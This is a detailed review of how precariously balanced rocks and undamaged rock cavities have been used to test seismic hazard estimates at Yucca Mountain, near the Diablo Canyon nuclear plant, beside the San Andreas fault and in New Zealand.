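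The cores were at most 288 mm across, and the engineers estimated that each was generally at least five times as wide as the cavities in it. The tests therefore covered cavities of up to about 6 cm, while some in the mountain are nearly 2 m across. To assess the larger cavities, the engineers traced real ones from maps of the tunnel walls and simulated how the rock around them would crack. In the simulations, long fractures linked neighbouring cavities before the rock reached its full strength. The bound on past shaking is looser than it could be if large cavities fail at lower strains than the cores did, and too strict if they fail at higher strains.

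The test also assumes that geologists would recognise any damage. They inspected 1,444 cavities in the tunnel maps. Fractures more than a metre long cut through only seven of them and shear fractures through five, and none had appreciable damage to its walls. The many short cracks between cavities do not join up as the simulations predict for earthquake damage, and the geologists attribute them to cooling. This interpretation seems sound for widespread damage, which would be hard to miss, but is less certain for slight damage near the lower end of the strain range.

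The calculation also assumes one constant hazard curve for all 12.8 million years, which makes the evidence from the cavities look weaker than it is, because the region was far more active early in that period. Stamatakos estimates that the Bare Mountain fault, a large fault within 20 km of the site, slipped about 1 to 3 mm a year when the crust was stretching rapidly in the Miocene, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 mm a year in recent geological time. If large earthquakes were correspondingly more common then, the cavities survived more of them than the calculation assumes. The present rate of damaging shaking would then have to be below the average rate that their survival allows.

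Some branches of a logic tree can pass the test even when the mean hazard curve fails. Baker and colleagues find that the features are less clearly inconsistent with the 5th and 15th fractiles, which suggests that some branches of the 1998 logic tree were compatible with them. Suppose that 15% of the weight was on branches that each gave the cavities at least a 5% chance of survival. The whole tree would then give them at least a 0.75% chance, which is low but far higher than 10⁻²⁵. Fractile curves combine parts of different branches, so they cannot show exactly how much weight the compatible branches had. The evidence is a strong reason to shift weight towards the branches with lower hazard, but it does not show that the experts had overlooked the correct answer.

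### What the Department of Energy did with the evidence

The department knew about the balanced rocks before the survival calculations were complete. Its contractor, Bechtel SAIC, wrote *Technical Basis Document No. 14* (2004) partly to settle open questions with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The document includes a section on what precarious rocks imply for ground motion at Yucca Mountain. It also calculates how falling rock and shaking would damage the waste containers at peak ground velocities of 2.44 and 5.35 m/s.

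The hazard curve assigns a peak ground velocity (PGV) of 2.44 m/s an annual rate of 10⁻⁶. At that rate, the cavities should have experienced such shaking about 13 times, and if the rock had the weaker properties, the shaking would have damaged them every time. The PGV of 5.35 m/s is above the whole range of damaging PGVs even for the stronger tuff.

Purvance's team later subjected the nine rocks and stacks to simulated shaking from 16 records that the project had prepared for its long-term safety analysis. Hanks and colleagues report that 13 of the 16 records for an annual rate of 10⁻⁵ toppled most or all of the nine. This result is limited evidence against the project's estimates, because a rock that has been fragile for 60,000 years has a 55% chance of never having experienced shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years. The stronger objection is that, according to the mean curve, much weaker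 shaking that would also topple these rocks occurs far more often.

The cavities had a more definite influence on the hazard curve. In a 2005 report that Hanks and colleagues summarise, the contractor concluded that shaking had not reached the damage threshold since the tuff formed, and used that conclusion to construct a "bounded" hazard curve for PGV at the repository. The analysts combined two profiles of wave speed in the rock, two sets of rock properties and two frequency ranges, which gave eight estimates of the PGV at which damage begins. They modified the original hazard curve with each estimate and averaged the results. The bounded curve relies only on the cavities.

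The bounded hazard curve goes further than the survival of the cavities can justify, because it treats a ground motion that has not been exceeded as a limit. Hanks and colleagues distinguish shaking that has not occurred from shaking that cannot occur. Cavities that stayed undamaged for 12.8 million years limit the rate of damaging shaking to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year at the 5% level. Shaking with a true rate of 10⁻⁸ a year would have had an 88% chance of not occurring in that time. The cavities therefore provide almost no evidence about how strong shaking at that rate could be, and the project had to consider rates that low. Cutting off the curve there requires a physical argument about the strength of rock or the limits of earthquake sources.

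When the department applied for a licence in 2008, it still based its hazard assessment on the 1998 PSHA. Stamatakos writes that it adjusted the results for the rock and soil at the repository and at the surface buildings, then used them for design and for short-term and long-term safety assessments. He also plots the mean PGA and PGV curves for the reference rock outcrop with and without the department's "conditioning". The department therefore modified the curves even for the reference outcrop, but that alone doesn't show how much the cavities contributed to the change. His review, which does not necessarily reflect the commission's position, places the balanced rocks and cavities below the 1998 mean curve, as Hanks and colleagues had done.

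The obvious next step was a new PSHA that used the newer ground-motion models and checked the results against the rocks and cavities. Hanks and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had done or even planned one. The department had ended the repository project by then, and the researchers doubted that anyone would apply their findings at Yucca Mountain itself.

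## Double Rock: removing hazard estimates near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant

The rocks and cavities at Yucca Mountain contradicted the 1998 hazard curve, but nobody used them to revise the hazard analysis. In 2020 Rood and colleagues revised the hazard estimates for Double Rock, a site on the coast of central California, by using the survival of a single balanced rock to decide which of 20,000 alternative hazard curves to keep. The site is close to the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, whose operator, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), was the study's main funder.

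Most of the hazard at Double Rock comes from the Hosgri fault, about 6 km offshore. The two sides of this fault slide past each other horizontally, and its characteristic earthquake has a mean magnitude of 7.1. The plant's logic tree has five branches for the fault's slip rate (the average speed at which the two sides move), ranging from 0.6 to 3.1 mm a year. For a magnitude 7 earthquake 5 km away, the tree's ground-motion branches give median PGAs from 0.27 to 0.50 g. The plant is at a similar distance from the fault and stands on similar ground, so the rocks at Double Rock can be used to test the same earthquake sources that control the plant's hazard.

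### Seven rocks on former sea stacks

The balanced rocks stand on two former sea stacks made of chert, a hard rock that resists weathering. Waves cut platforms around the stacks about 125,000 and 80,000 years ago, when sea level was high. The sea then fell while the land slowly rose. Steep layers and fractures split the chert into slabs that average 2.6 m high, 2.1 m wide and 0.7 m thick. Slabs occasionally fall off, and sometimes a detached one is left standing after its neighbours have gone.

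A third stack nearby still stands in the surf, and waves quickly strip slabs from it. Rood and colleagues infer that no balanced rock could have lasted long on the older stacks while waves still reached them, so the age of the platforms is a firm upper limit on the age of the rocks.

The team searched both outcrops and chose seven rocks that it could reach and measure well. Caklais and colleagues estimated that a peak ground acceleration of about 0.4 g would have an even chance of toppling the least stable rock, DRW1, which weighs about 10 tons. The most stable would need about 1.3 g for the same chance. All seven stand against the outcrop and can fall only away from it.

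### Dating the fall of neighbouring slabs

The team dated these rocks by finding when the slabs around them fell. It could not use the same method as for the granite boulders inland, because these rocks did not emerge gradually from soil. A slab shields the rock face behind it from cosmic rays, and once the slab falls, the face collects beryllium-10 much faster. A balanced rock reached its present shape when the last slab around it fell, so the most recently exposed face gives its fragility age.

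The team sampled every accessible side of the seven rocks. The 31 ages range from 17,000 ± 2,000 to 95,000 ± 9,000 years. Their spread is similar across the whole site, on each outcrop and around single rocks. The team took this as a sign that all seven rocks had formed by the same process over the same period, so it pooled the samples. The six samples in the youngest cluster have an average age of 21,000 ± 2,400 years (90% confidence interval), which the team used as the fragility age of every rock.

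Pooling the ages is risky because one of the rocks could have lost a neighbour later than the average suggests. It makes little difference for DRW1, though. The faces around that rock are 22,000 ± 2,000 to 39,000 ± 4,000 years old, and the youngest gives nearly the same age as the cluster.

None of the dated faces is younger than about 17,000 years. The climate became warmer and drier around that time, which may have made slabs fall less often. Because chert weathers slowly in any climate, Rood and colleagues think it more likely that no earthquake since then has been strong enough to shake slabs down. They call this speculation, and the survival test does not depend on it.

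### Three checks on the ages

Beryllium-10 that built up before the sea withdrew would make the faces look too old. To measure it, the team sampled a notch that waves are cutting today. The notch contained about 5,300 atoms per gram, 7% of the average in the dated samples, and the team subtracted this amount from each dated sample.

Erosion has the opposite effect. The team estimated an erosion rate of about 2.5 mm per thousand years from the volume of fallen chert at the foot of the outcrops, the area of the rock faces above and the minimum age of the ground the debris lies on. Correcting for erosion would raise the ages by about 9%, so leaving it out makes the test slightly more lenient. But erosion also thins the rocks. At that rate, a surface would lose about 5 cm in 21,000 years, enough to matter for a slab 70 cm thick. The team argues that most of the debris consists of whole slabs,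 so the surfaces themselves must have worn away much more slowly.

The check on shielding is less reassuring. The team calculated that a face behind an average slab still collects beryllium-10 at 7.3% of the rate on open, level ground. The published ages don't account for this, and Rood and colleagues describe the effect as minor. The error grows with the time the face spent behind the slab. Over 60,000 years, 7.3% adds up to about 4,400 years of open exposure, so a face that lost its slab 16,600 years ago could look 21,000 years old. The error would be larger on a vertical face, because the outcrop blocks part of the sky even after the slab has gone. It would be smaller if other slabs had covered the face for most of that time, or if the fallen slabs were thicker than average. The team thinks the fallen slabs probably were thicker, because it had picked slender slabs to study. Behind a slab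 more than 0.92 m thick, the rate is less than 5% of that on open ground.

### Testing 20,000 hazard curves one at a time

At Yucca Mountain, Baker and colleagues had scaled the whole mean hazard curve, a method that doesn't identify which models caused the error. At Double Rock, the team tested the alternatives within the logic tree.

The Double Rock study started from PG&E's 2015 probabilistic seismic hazard analysis for the plant, recalculated for Double Rock with ground-motion models that drop the ergodic assumption. Rood and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to test an ergodic hazard curve with rocks from one site, because such a curve relies on averages over many sites. Without the assumption, uncertainty about how this particular site shakes goes into the logic tree. The tree's branches give very different hazard estimates because there are few recordings of strong shaking near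 Double Rock, and a rock that has stood there for thousands of years supplies some of the missing information.

The team drew 20,000 equally weighted curves from the logic tree. For each curve, it calculated how often DRW1 should topple, then used the survival formula to find the rock's chance of lasting 21,000 years. If that chance was below 5%, the team set the curve's weight to zero. It then divided the full weight equally among the remaining curves. Under this cutoff, a curve is kept only if its calculated toppling rate for DRW1 is less than about once in 7,000 years.

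The table shows the PGA at an annual rate of 10⁻⁴, a return period of 10,000 years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hazard curve | 1.02 g | 0.74 g |
| 5th fractile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g |
| 95th fractile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g |
| Range between the fractiles | 1.04 g | 0.53 g |

The mean falls by 27% and the range narrows by 49%. All of the narrowing is at the top, because a standing rock is evidence only against curves that predict too much shaking. The 5th fractile falls slightly, which on its own would widen the range. Any rule that discards high curves would narrow the range, so the narrowing isn't evidence that the test was right.

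To see how firm the result is, the team repeated the calculation with three fragility ages (18,600, 21,000 and 23,400 years) and three values of DRW1's median strength (0.27, 0.45 and 0.74 g). The reduction in the mean ranged from 8%, for the youngest and strongest version of the rock, to 51% for the oldest and weakest. These percentages correspond to means of about 0.94 and 0.50 g. (The paper prints "0.87 to 1.65 g" beside them, which must be a mistake, because 1.65 g is above the original mean.)

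All nine combinations lower the mean, which was almost certain once the test removed any high curves. The size of the reduction is more informative, and it depends mainly on the rock's strength. The rock's age makes little difference within the range the team tried, although the shielding example above falls outside that range. The spread in strength is an assumption.

### A hard cutoff and a single rock

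A curve that gives DRW1 a 4.9% chance of survival loses all its weight, while one that gives it 5.1% keeps its full weight, as does one that gives it 60%. Rood and colleagues reply that 5% is the usual level in hypothesis tests and that other researchers can choose their own. They also mention Bayesian updating, which reweights curves gradually and needs no cutoff. Some of them later used it at Lovejoy Buttes.

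They hesitated to use it here because it can disturb the structure of the logic tree, but rejecting curves does this too. Suppose that fast and slow slip rates have equal weight, as do strong and weak ground-motion models, so each of the four combinations has 25%. If the rock rules out only the combination of fast slip and strong shaking, the other three get a third each. The weight of the fast slip rate drops from 50% to 33%, and that rate now occurs only with the weak model, even though the experts had judged the two questions separately. This is a fair reading of the evidence, which counts only against the combination, but nobody can simply copy the new weights back into the separate parts of the tree. The team recommends that experts look at which branches produced the rejected curves and consider whether they need better models instead of new weights.

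Relying on a single rock is harder to defend. The team considered using DRW1 together with DRW3, the second most fragile. If they rejected only hazard curves under which both rocks would have toppled, the sturdier DRW3 would set the limit and DRW1 would add nothing. The researchers saw no reason to trust DRW1 less than the others, so they used it alone. DRW1 is also nearly symmetrical, which suits the standard rocking equations, whereas five of the seven rocks are lopsided.

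But choosing the weakest of seven rocks also favours one whose strength the team has underestimated. If all seven were equally strong and the errors in the estimates were as large as the team assumed, the lowest estimate would typically be about a third too low. The bias is smaller at Double Rock because the rocks differ in strength. DRW1 was also too heavy and too high on the outcrop for a pull test, so the team knows nothing about the hidden part of its contact. The rocking equations may overstate DRW1's chance of toppling, because they describe freestanding blocks that can fall either way and DRW1 can fall in only one direction. The equations are also two-dimensional, which usually has the opposite effect of making a rock seem too strong.

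### Did the rock rule out 93% of the curves?

Before testing the curves separately, the team made a quicker comparison using the Yucca Mountain method. It lowered the mean curve until DRW1 had a 5% chance of survival, and the lowered curve lay near the 7th fractile of the original set. If the individual curves don't cross, 93% of the weight is inconsistent with the rock. When one boulder is inconsistent with nearly all the estimates in a detailed hazard study, there is a serious possibility that the boulder's strength or age is wrong. Because the comparison uses the shape of the mean curve, the team treats the 93% as a guide to what the rock could rule out and considers the separate tests more accurate.

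Rood and colleagues do not report how many curves the separate tests removed, but it was probably far fewer than 93%. If only the lowest 7% of the weight had survived, curves below the original 5th fractile of 0.47 g would make up about 70% of the remaining weight, and the revised mean could hardly be as high as 0.74 g.

The revised curves look too high for the test that the paper describes. After the revision, 5% of the weight is still on curves that reach 0.97 g or more at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year. On a curve shaped like Baker's single-fault example, shaking above 0.45 g is nearly eight times as common as shaking above 0.97 g. If shaking above 0.45 g topples DRW1 at least half the time, and shaking above 0.97 g always does, such a curve implies that it would topple about once in 2,300 years and have a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting 21,000 years. The test should have removed that curve,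 and one that reaches 0.97 g at the same rate would have to be much flatter to pass.

The meaning of the 0.45 g may be part of the explanation. In their methods section, the researchers define the fragility function as the running total of each shaking level's contribution to the toppling rate. By that definition, half of the expected topplings come from shaking below 0.45 g, and the rock needs stronger shaking to have an even chance of falling. DRW1 would then be sturdier than it seems, and the 93% would be too high. If 0.45 g is instead the level that gives the rock an even chance of falling, the surviving curves should be lower than the published ones, and the true reduction would be more than 27%. The published numbers don't show which interpretation is right, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

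### Who paid for the study and who reviewed it

A lower hazard estimate could save the operator of a nuclear plant money. Co-author Dylan Rood said in a 2020 AGU press release, *Precariously balanced rocks inform earthquake risk*, that dating such rocks could "save huge costs in seismic engineering". Three of the eleven authors, Christopher Madugo, Albert Kottke and William Page, worked for PG&E. The US National Science Foundation, the British Society for Geomorphology and Australia's nuclear science organisation also contributed funds. The authors declared no conflict of interest.

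The funding is a reason to look closely at the choices that lower the estimate, especially the use of the weakest rock. Several other choices raise it, such as leaving out erosion when calculating the ages. The journal published the review history with the paper. Three of the four reviewers, Hanks, Baker and Glenn Biasi, were named. They knew the method very well, but Hanks and Baker had developed it for Yucca Mountain with Norman Abrahamson, who also co-wrote the Double Rock study.

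Some accounts of the study overstated its findings. The AGU release describes the 27% as a reduction in the average size of the earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years, but it is a reduction in the strength of shaking. Kharita (2020), in *Rocks ready to roll improve seismic hazard models*, suggests that the estimates behind building codes may be too high, but the team had tested a model made for one power plant, at one site, and not the national maps.

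### The plant's later seismic assessments

In 2022 California extended the plant's operation through 2030 and required a reassessment of its seismic hazard. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* (2024) lists three of the Double Rock authors, Madugo, Kottke and Tania Gonzalez, among its contributors, but none of its chapter or section headings mentions balanced rocks. For the new hazard curves, PG&E kept the 2015 ground-motion models and adjusted the slip rates of the Hosgri fault and a smaller fault nearby, along with a factor for how earthquakes recur on the Hosgri. None of these adjustments removes hazard curves that are inconsistent with the rocks.

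The update raised the shaking used to assess the plant by 3%. A state review body, the Independent Peer Review Panel (2026), thinks the Hosgri slip rate should be higher still. PG&E's mean rate was 1.68 mm a year in 2015 and 2.07 in the update. The panel favours 2.6, based on a recent survey of the sea floor. PG&E estimates that this rate would double the increase to 6%.

The rocks are relevant to this dispute because a fault that slips faster produces more earthquakes for them to survive. The table gives the expected number of earthquakes in 21,000 years if every large Hosgri earthquake moves the fault by 2 m and no other earthquake matters. It also gives the highest chance of toppling in each earthquake that would still leave DRW1 a 5% chance of surviving them all.

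| Slip rate | Expected earthquakes | Highest chance of toppling in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mm a year | 6 | 48% |
| 1.68 mm a year | 18 | 17% |
| 2.07 mm a year | 22 | 14% |
| 2.6 mm a year | 27 | 11% |
| 3.1 mm a year | 33 | 9% |

If the panel is right about the slip rate, each earthquake must have shaken Double Rock even less than the rocks' survival would otherwise require. A higher slip rate may therefore not raise the hazard as much as PG&E calculated, because PG&E left the ground-motion models unchanged. The correct slip rate can't be determined from the rocks, because a fast fault with weak shaking explains their survival as well as a slow fault with stronger shaking.

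The fragile rocks at Double Rock cover a suitable period for testing today's hazard. The Independent Peer Review Panel cites a 2016 study suggesting that the fault's slip has sped up, from an average of 0.21 mm a year over the past 2.6 million years to 2.17 mm a year over the past 20,000. The panel argues that slip rates from much older features may therefore understate today's hazard. DRW1 has been fragile for about 20,000 years.

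The 27% reduction would not apply in full to the plant, because part of it may reflect how the ground at Double Rock responds. PG&E found that rapid shaking, the kind that matters most for PGA, is weaker than average at the plant. A preliminary analysis attributed about half of this effect to the region and half to the plant's own ground. Double Rock could share the regional half, but the plant's half would need separate evidence, and only three recordings from the plant were available to measure it. PG&E (2025) says it will do any further studies under its Long Term Seismic Program. It could use such a study to test the updated curves for Double Rock against DRW1, and then estimate how much of any reduction applies at the plant.

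## Lovejoy Buttes: five balanced rocks beside the San Andreas fault

At Double Rock, the researchers relied on one balanced rock and gave no weight to any hazard curve that failed the test. Three of them, Anna Rood, Peter Stafford and Dylan Rood, used five rocks beside the San Andreas fault in a paper published in January 2024. For each branch of a hazard model, they calculated the chance that all five rocks would still be standing, and adjusted the branch's weight in proportion to that chance. This reduced the mean estimate of shaking at a return period of 10,000 years by 65%.

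### The site and the hazard model

Lovejoy Buttes is a group of granite outcrops in northern Los Angeles County, 15 km from the Mojave section of the San Andreas fault, the section closest to greater Los Angeles. Brune estimated the strength of a rock there in 1999. SCEC's *Evolution of precariously balanced rocks (PBRs) in the Mojave desert* describes a later dating project, for which researchers chose the site because of its high seismic hazard. They compared how balanced rocks had formed at Lovejoy Buttes, which has been through many San Andreas earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5, and at Granite Pediment, in a seismically quiet part of the same desert.

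For the 2024 study, the team collected rock samples in 2021 and 2022 and measured their beryllium-10 to find out when the loss of soil left each boulder free to fall. They also put coloured markers on the boulders to help build three-dimensional models. According to Live Science's *Balanced boulders on San Andreas fault*, the five rocks provide evidence about shaking over the last 50,000 years. If large earthquakes strike there every 200 years, the interval American Scientist assumed for a site near Palmdale, about 250 have struck in that time.

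The team described each rock's strength with a fragility function that depends on both PGA and PGV/PGA (Nature World News, 2023). The ratio matters so close to the San Andreas because large earthquakes tend to produce longer pushes than small ones with the same PGA.

The hazard model combined UCERF3, the statewide earthquake forecast, with SWUS, a set of ground-motion models for the southwestern United States. Each branch of its logic tree paired one version of the forecast with one version of the ground-motion model.

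### Why five rocks are not five independent tests

A correct hazard model has to be consistent with all five rocks still standing. The rocks went through the same earthquakes, so the probability that all of them survived is not the product of their five separate probabilities, as it would be if they stood on different continents. If, by chance, no very strong shaking occurred at Lovejoy Buttes in the last 10,000 years, all five survived for the same reason, and multiplying the probabilities would count that reason five times.

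An invented example shows how large the mistake of treating the rocks as independent can be. Five rocks have each been fragile for 10,000 years, and each topples at an average rate of 0.0001 a year. Each has a 37% chance of survival, so if they topple independently, the chance that all five survive is 0.7%. But if the only shaking strong enough to topple any of them occurs on average once in 10,000 years and always topples all five, that chance is 37%, and the other four rocks add nothing to the evidence from the first.

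Suppose instead that the dangerous shaking occurs once in 2,000 years and gives each rock a 20% chance of toppling, independently of the others, because the outcome depends on how that particular rock moves. Each rock still topples at a rate of 0.0001 a year. The chance that at least one of the five falls in a given earthquake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With five such earthquakes expected in 10,000 years, the joint chance of survival is exp(−5 × 0.67), or 3.5%, so the additional rocks do strengthen the evidence in this case.

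Both cases follow from the same formula. Let λₖ be the yearly rate of shaking of type k (a particular combination of PGA and PGV/PGA), and let pᵢₖ be the chance that it topples rock i. If the rocks fall independently once the shaking is known, the rate at which at least one of them falls is

r_J = Σₖ λₖ [1 − (1 − p₁ₖ)(1 − p₂ₖ) … (1 − p₅ₖ)],

and the chance that all five survive for T years is exp(−r_J T). The result always lies between the product of the five separate chances and the smallest of them. When the rocks have different ages, the analyst adds up the expected number of destructive events period by period, including in each period only the rocks that were already fragile.

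Rood, Stafford and Rood used the joint probability for the whole group and included the uncertainty in each rock's strength and age. That uncertainty can matter more than the number of rocks. Suppose a branch implies that shaking strong enough to topple a rock occurs once every 1,000 years on average. If the rock has been fragile for 10,000 years, its chance of surviving that long is 0.005%. If there is a 10% chance that the rock is sturdier than it looks, and that shaking strong enough to topple it occurs only once every 10,000 years, the average survival chance rises to 3.7%, about 800 times higher. How strongly a rock counts against a high hazard estimate therefore depends on how much uncertainty the analyst assigns to its strength and age.

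The strength of the evidence from five rocks also depends on whether their errors are shared. If each rock independently had a 10% chance of being much sturdier than it looked, the chance that all five were would be one in 100,000, but if the same mistake affected all five, the chance would still be 10%. Errors in measuring each boulder's hidden contact are mostly independent, but errors in the equations that convert a boulder's shape into a toppling probability are not. McPhillips and Chen criticized such equations in 2026, noting that most fragility estimates come from empirical formulas that represent a rock by only a few geometric measurements. They were not writing about Lovejoy Buttes specifically, but a bias in these formulas could make all five rocks there look too weak.

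Calculating the chance that all five rocks survived also doesn't fully solve the problem of relying on the weakest one. That chance can't be higher than the most fragile rock's own chance of survival, so if the team underestimated that rock's strength, the joint probability would be too low as well. Allowing for a wide enough range of possible strengths for that rock reduces the effect.

### Reweighting the branches

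In Bayesian updating, the analyst multiplies each branch's original weight by the chance of joint survival under that branch, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new weights add up to one. The following example is invented and has only three branches.

| Branch | PGA at 10⁻⁴ a year | Weight before | Chance that all five rocks survive | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
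| Low | 0.4 g | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 86% |
| Middle | 0.8 g | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 14% |
| High | 1.2 g | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.1% |

The weighted average PGA falls from 0.92 g to 0.46 g. (A real analysis averages the rates at each level of shaking, not the levels at each rate, but the effect is similar.) The 5% cutoff used at Double Rock would have removed the middle and high branches and left an estimate of 0.4 g with no uncertainty. Bayesian updating keeps the middle branch because it started with half of the weight, which partly offsets its poor fit to the rocks.

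The products sum to 0.035, which is the probability that the rocks would survive under the whole logic tree with its original weights. Analysts can easily overlook this number because they divide by it to get the new weights, and it doesn't appear in the result.

If the rocks were so much more fragile that every survival chance in the table was 1,000 times smaller, the new weights would be exactly the same, and so would the updated average and range. But the rocks' chance of surviving would then be only 0.03% even on the low branch, and about one in 29,000 across the whole tree. It would be sensible to conclude that none of the three branches is right, but the update could not show this, because Bayes' rule compares the branches only with one another.

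### A 65% reduction in the mean

For shaking with an annual rate of 10⁻⁴, Rood and colleagues found that the rocks lowered the mean estimate by 65% and narrowed the range between the 5th and 95th fractiles by 72%. The earlier test against 20 rocks, *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA*, lowered the mean by no more than 7%. The two results are for different return periods and hazard models. The earlier study also removed only one ground-motion model, whereas the new method could change the weights throughout the logic tree, including those for the earthquake forecast.

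Most of the narrowing comes from the drop in the hazard estimates. If every estimate had simply fallen by 65%, the range would also have shrunk by 65%, with no gain in relative certainty. The updated range is 28% of its original width and the updated mean is 35% of its original value, so the range narrowed by only a fifth relative to the mean. The same calculation for Double Rock, where the mean fell by 27% and the range by 49%, gives a narrowing of 30%. The main result at Lovejoy Buttes is therefore the large drop in the estimate, much more than the gain in certainty.

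A drop this large suggests that the original model may be flawed. At Double Rock, the 5th fractile of the original estimates was 46% of the mean. If the estimates for Lovejoy Buttes had a similar spread, a drop to 35% of the original mean would put the updated mean below the original 5th fractile. The updated estimate would then come mainly from branches that the experts had thought very unlikely.

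This could happen in two ways. The experts may have included the right model but given it too little weight, and Bayesian updating would correct that. Or every branch may share a flaw, such as too much scatter from one earthquake to the next. Updating then shifts weight to the branches that come closest to matching the rocks' survival, perhaps because an error in their earthquake rates offsets the error in the scatter. The updated range would reflect only the disagreement among those few branches, not the possibility that the true curve lies below them all. The range would also be too narrow if all the rocks are sturdier than the team calculated, but in that case the true curve could lie well above it.

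The authors recognised that the problem might go beyond the weights. They wrote that the inconsistency was large enough that both the earthquake sources and the ground-motion models for the southern San Andreas needed to be re-evaluated. In the university's press release, *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA* (Cano Bordajandi), Anna Rood added that it "raises important questions about our understanding of earthquake processes". This seems the best reading of the result, and it is a reason not to treat the updated curve as a finished replacement for the old one.

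### Which part of the model could be wrong

Baker's example of a single fault with an earthquake every hundred years illustrates what could lower the 10,000-year shaking by 65%. In that example, one earthquake in a hundred exceeds the 10,000-year shaking, which is about 1.42 g. The table shows three ways to lower this to 0.50 g, each changing only one part of the model.

| Part that changes | Original value | Value needed | Median PGA in the next earthquake |
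|---|---|---|---|
| Time between earthquakes | 100 years | About 3,100 years | 0.376 g |
| Median PGA | 0.376 g | 0.13 g | 0.13 g |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.376 g |

Lovejoy Buttes is near a larger fault and its hazard model includes many more earthquakes, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. Still, a mistake in the earthquake rates probably isn't the whole explanation, because geologists can count past ruptures of the San Andreas in trenches and would probably notice an error of a factor of 30. A median nearly three times too high is also hard to accept for a distance of 15 km, where instruments have recorded many earthquakes.

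The reduction in scatter is also large, but 0.12 fits the low values that Anderson and Brune, and later Biasi and colleagues, had proposed for the variation between large earthquakes at a single site. The 65% may well come from a combination of somewhat lower medians, less scatter and perhaps fewer or smaller earthquakes. The five rocks alone can't separate these causes.

### What the 65% means for the next large earthquake

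Press coverage gave many readers the impression that the next great earthquake on the San Andreas will shake Los Angeles 65% less than expected. Live Science's headline said that the "Big One" won't be as destructive as once thought, and Nature World News wrote that the fault itself would probably shake 65% less. In the university's press release, which followed in January, Cano Bordajandi describes a "once-in-10,000-years earthquake" whose shaking would be 65% less violent than earlier estimates, which can be read the same way.

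The 10,000-year return period describes a level of shaking at one site, not an earthquake. Large earthquakes on this part of the fault are at most a few hundred years apart. If 50 of them occur in 10,000 years, the shaking with that return period is roughly the strongest at the site in any of the 50. The study lowered the estimate of this maximum, but the next large earthquake will probably produce weaker shaking than that.

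How hard the next earthquake is likely to shake the site depends on which part of the model was wrong. In the table, changing the scatter or the time between earthquakes leaves the median shaking at 0.376 g. If the scatter was too large, the next earthquake is much less likely to produce shaking far above the median. If earthquakes are rarer than the model assumed, the next one will probably come later but will be just as strong. The press reading would be right for this site only if the whole error were in the median.

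The 65% also can't be carried over to the return periods most building codes use. If all the error in Baker's example were in the scatter, correcting it would lower the estimated shaking by about 55% at a return period of 2,475 years and by about 30% at 475 years. Correcting an error in the median would instead lower the estimate by the same percentage at every return period.

The figure also does not apply to Los Angeles as a whole. The rocks stand on granite in the desert, while much of the city is built on sediment, which can strengthen shaking. If the rocks survived because seismic waves travelling to Lovejoy Buttes are unusually weak, a neighbourhood the same distance from the fault could still shake as hard as the old model predicted. If they survived because the fault produces fewer or smaller earthquakes than UCERF3 assumes, the hazard would be lower in the city too.

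### Too early for the national maps

*San Andreas fault may shake less than once feared* (Voosen, 2023) covered the study in the journal Science a month before the study was published. The US Geological Survey was then about to publish a new version of its national hazard model. Mark Petersen, who leads the model's development, told Science, "This is good data," but said it was too early to include the findings in the update, Live Science reported.

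His answer was reasonable even for someone who fully accepted the result. The reweighted branches belong to a particular combination of UCERF3 and SWUS at one site. To use the rocks in a national map, the agency would have to test its own models against them and decide how far from Lovejoy Buttes to apply any correction. Applying a 65% reduction across southern California would be unsafe if part of the reduction is due to the ground near the rocks, and applying it only at the site would barely change the map.

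Anna Rood wants modelers to use such tests while building a hazard model instead of after finishing it. She told Live Science that changes to the maps could affect building codes, disaster planning and insurance. She also said that designing too cautiously is not necessarily bad but can make buildings more expensive than necessary. The team next planned to test hazard estimates for the Cascadia subduction zone in the Pacific Northwest, which can produce magnitude 9 earthquakes.

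The updated model for Lovejoy Buttes fits the five rocks partly because the team adjusted its weights to fit them, so validating it requires other evidence. Rocks elsewhere along the fault could provide a fresh test, and the dating project that SCEC funded in 2011 had already sampled boulders at six other sites in southern California. If the Lovejoy Buttes rocks survived because of lower earthquake rates, the reweighted forecast should also explain the survival of rocks at other sites along the same part of the San Andreas. If it doesn't, locally weak shaking at Lovejoy Buttes becomes a more likely explanation.

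## New Zealand: balanced rocks in the assessment of a dam and a national hazard model

Petersen thought it too early to use the Lovejoy Buttes rocks in the US national maps. By then, balanced rocks in New Zealand had already helped determine how much shaking the country's largest concrete dam must withstand. Seismologists there are now using similar features to check a national hazard model.

### The pilot study of 28 rocks

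*Use of precariously-balanced rocks to test the New Zealand seismic hazard model* (Stirling and Anooshehpoor, 2004) made the first such comparison outside North America. Stirling and Anooshehpoor published the work in a journal in 2006. They looked for areas that had at least five precarious rocks and measured about 10 km by 10 km, the usual size of a grid cell in the national maps. They measured 12 schist rocks in Central Otago, in the south of the South Island, and 16 granite rocks at Mackay Downs, in the island's northwest. They estimated each rock's toppling acceleration by adding 30% to its quasi-static threshold.

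| Site | Rocks | Estimated toppling PGA | Nearest major active fault | Large earthquakes on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairnmuir Flat | 6 | 0.14–0.66 g | Dunstan, 2.9 km | Every 8,000 years |
| Dunstan Trail | 4 | 0.23–0.69 g | Ranfurly, 3.6 km | Every 8,000 years |
| Cardrona Valley | 2 | 0.27–0.35 g | Cardrona, 4.4 km | Every 7,500 years |
| Mackay Downs | 16 | 0.38–0.95 g | White Creek, 91 km | Not given |

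At the three Otago sites, the national model gave stronger shaking than the rocks seemed able to withstand. A version of the model that used only median shaking fitted the rocks better, as in the Mojave. At Mackay Downs the model was consistent with the rocks, but this was an easier test because the rocks are sturdier and no active fault is nearby.

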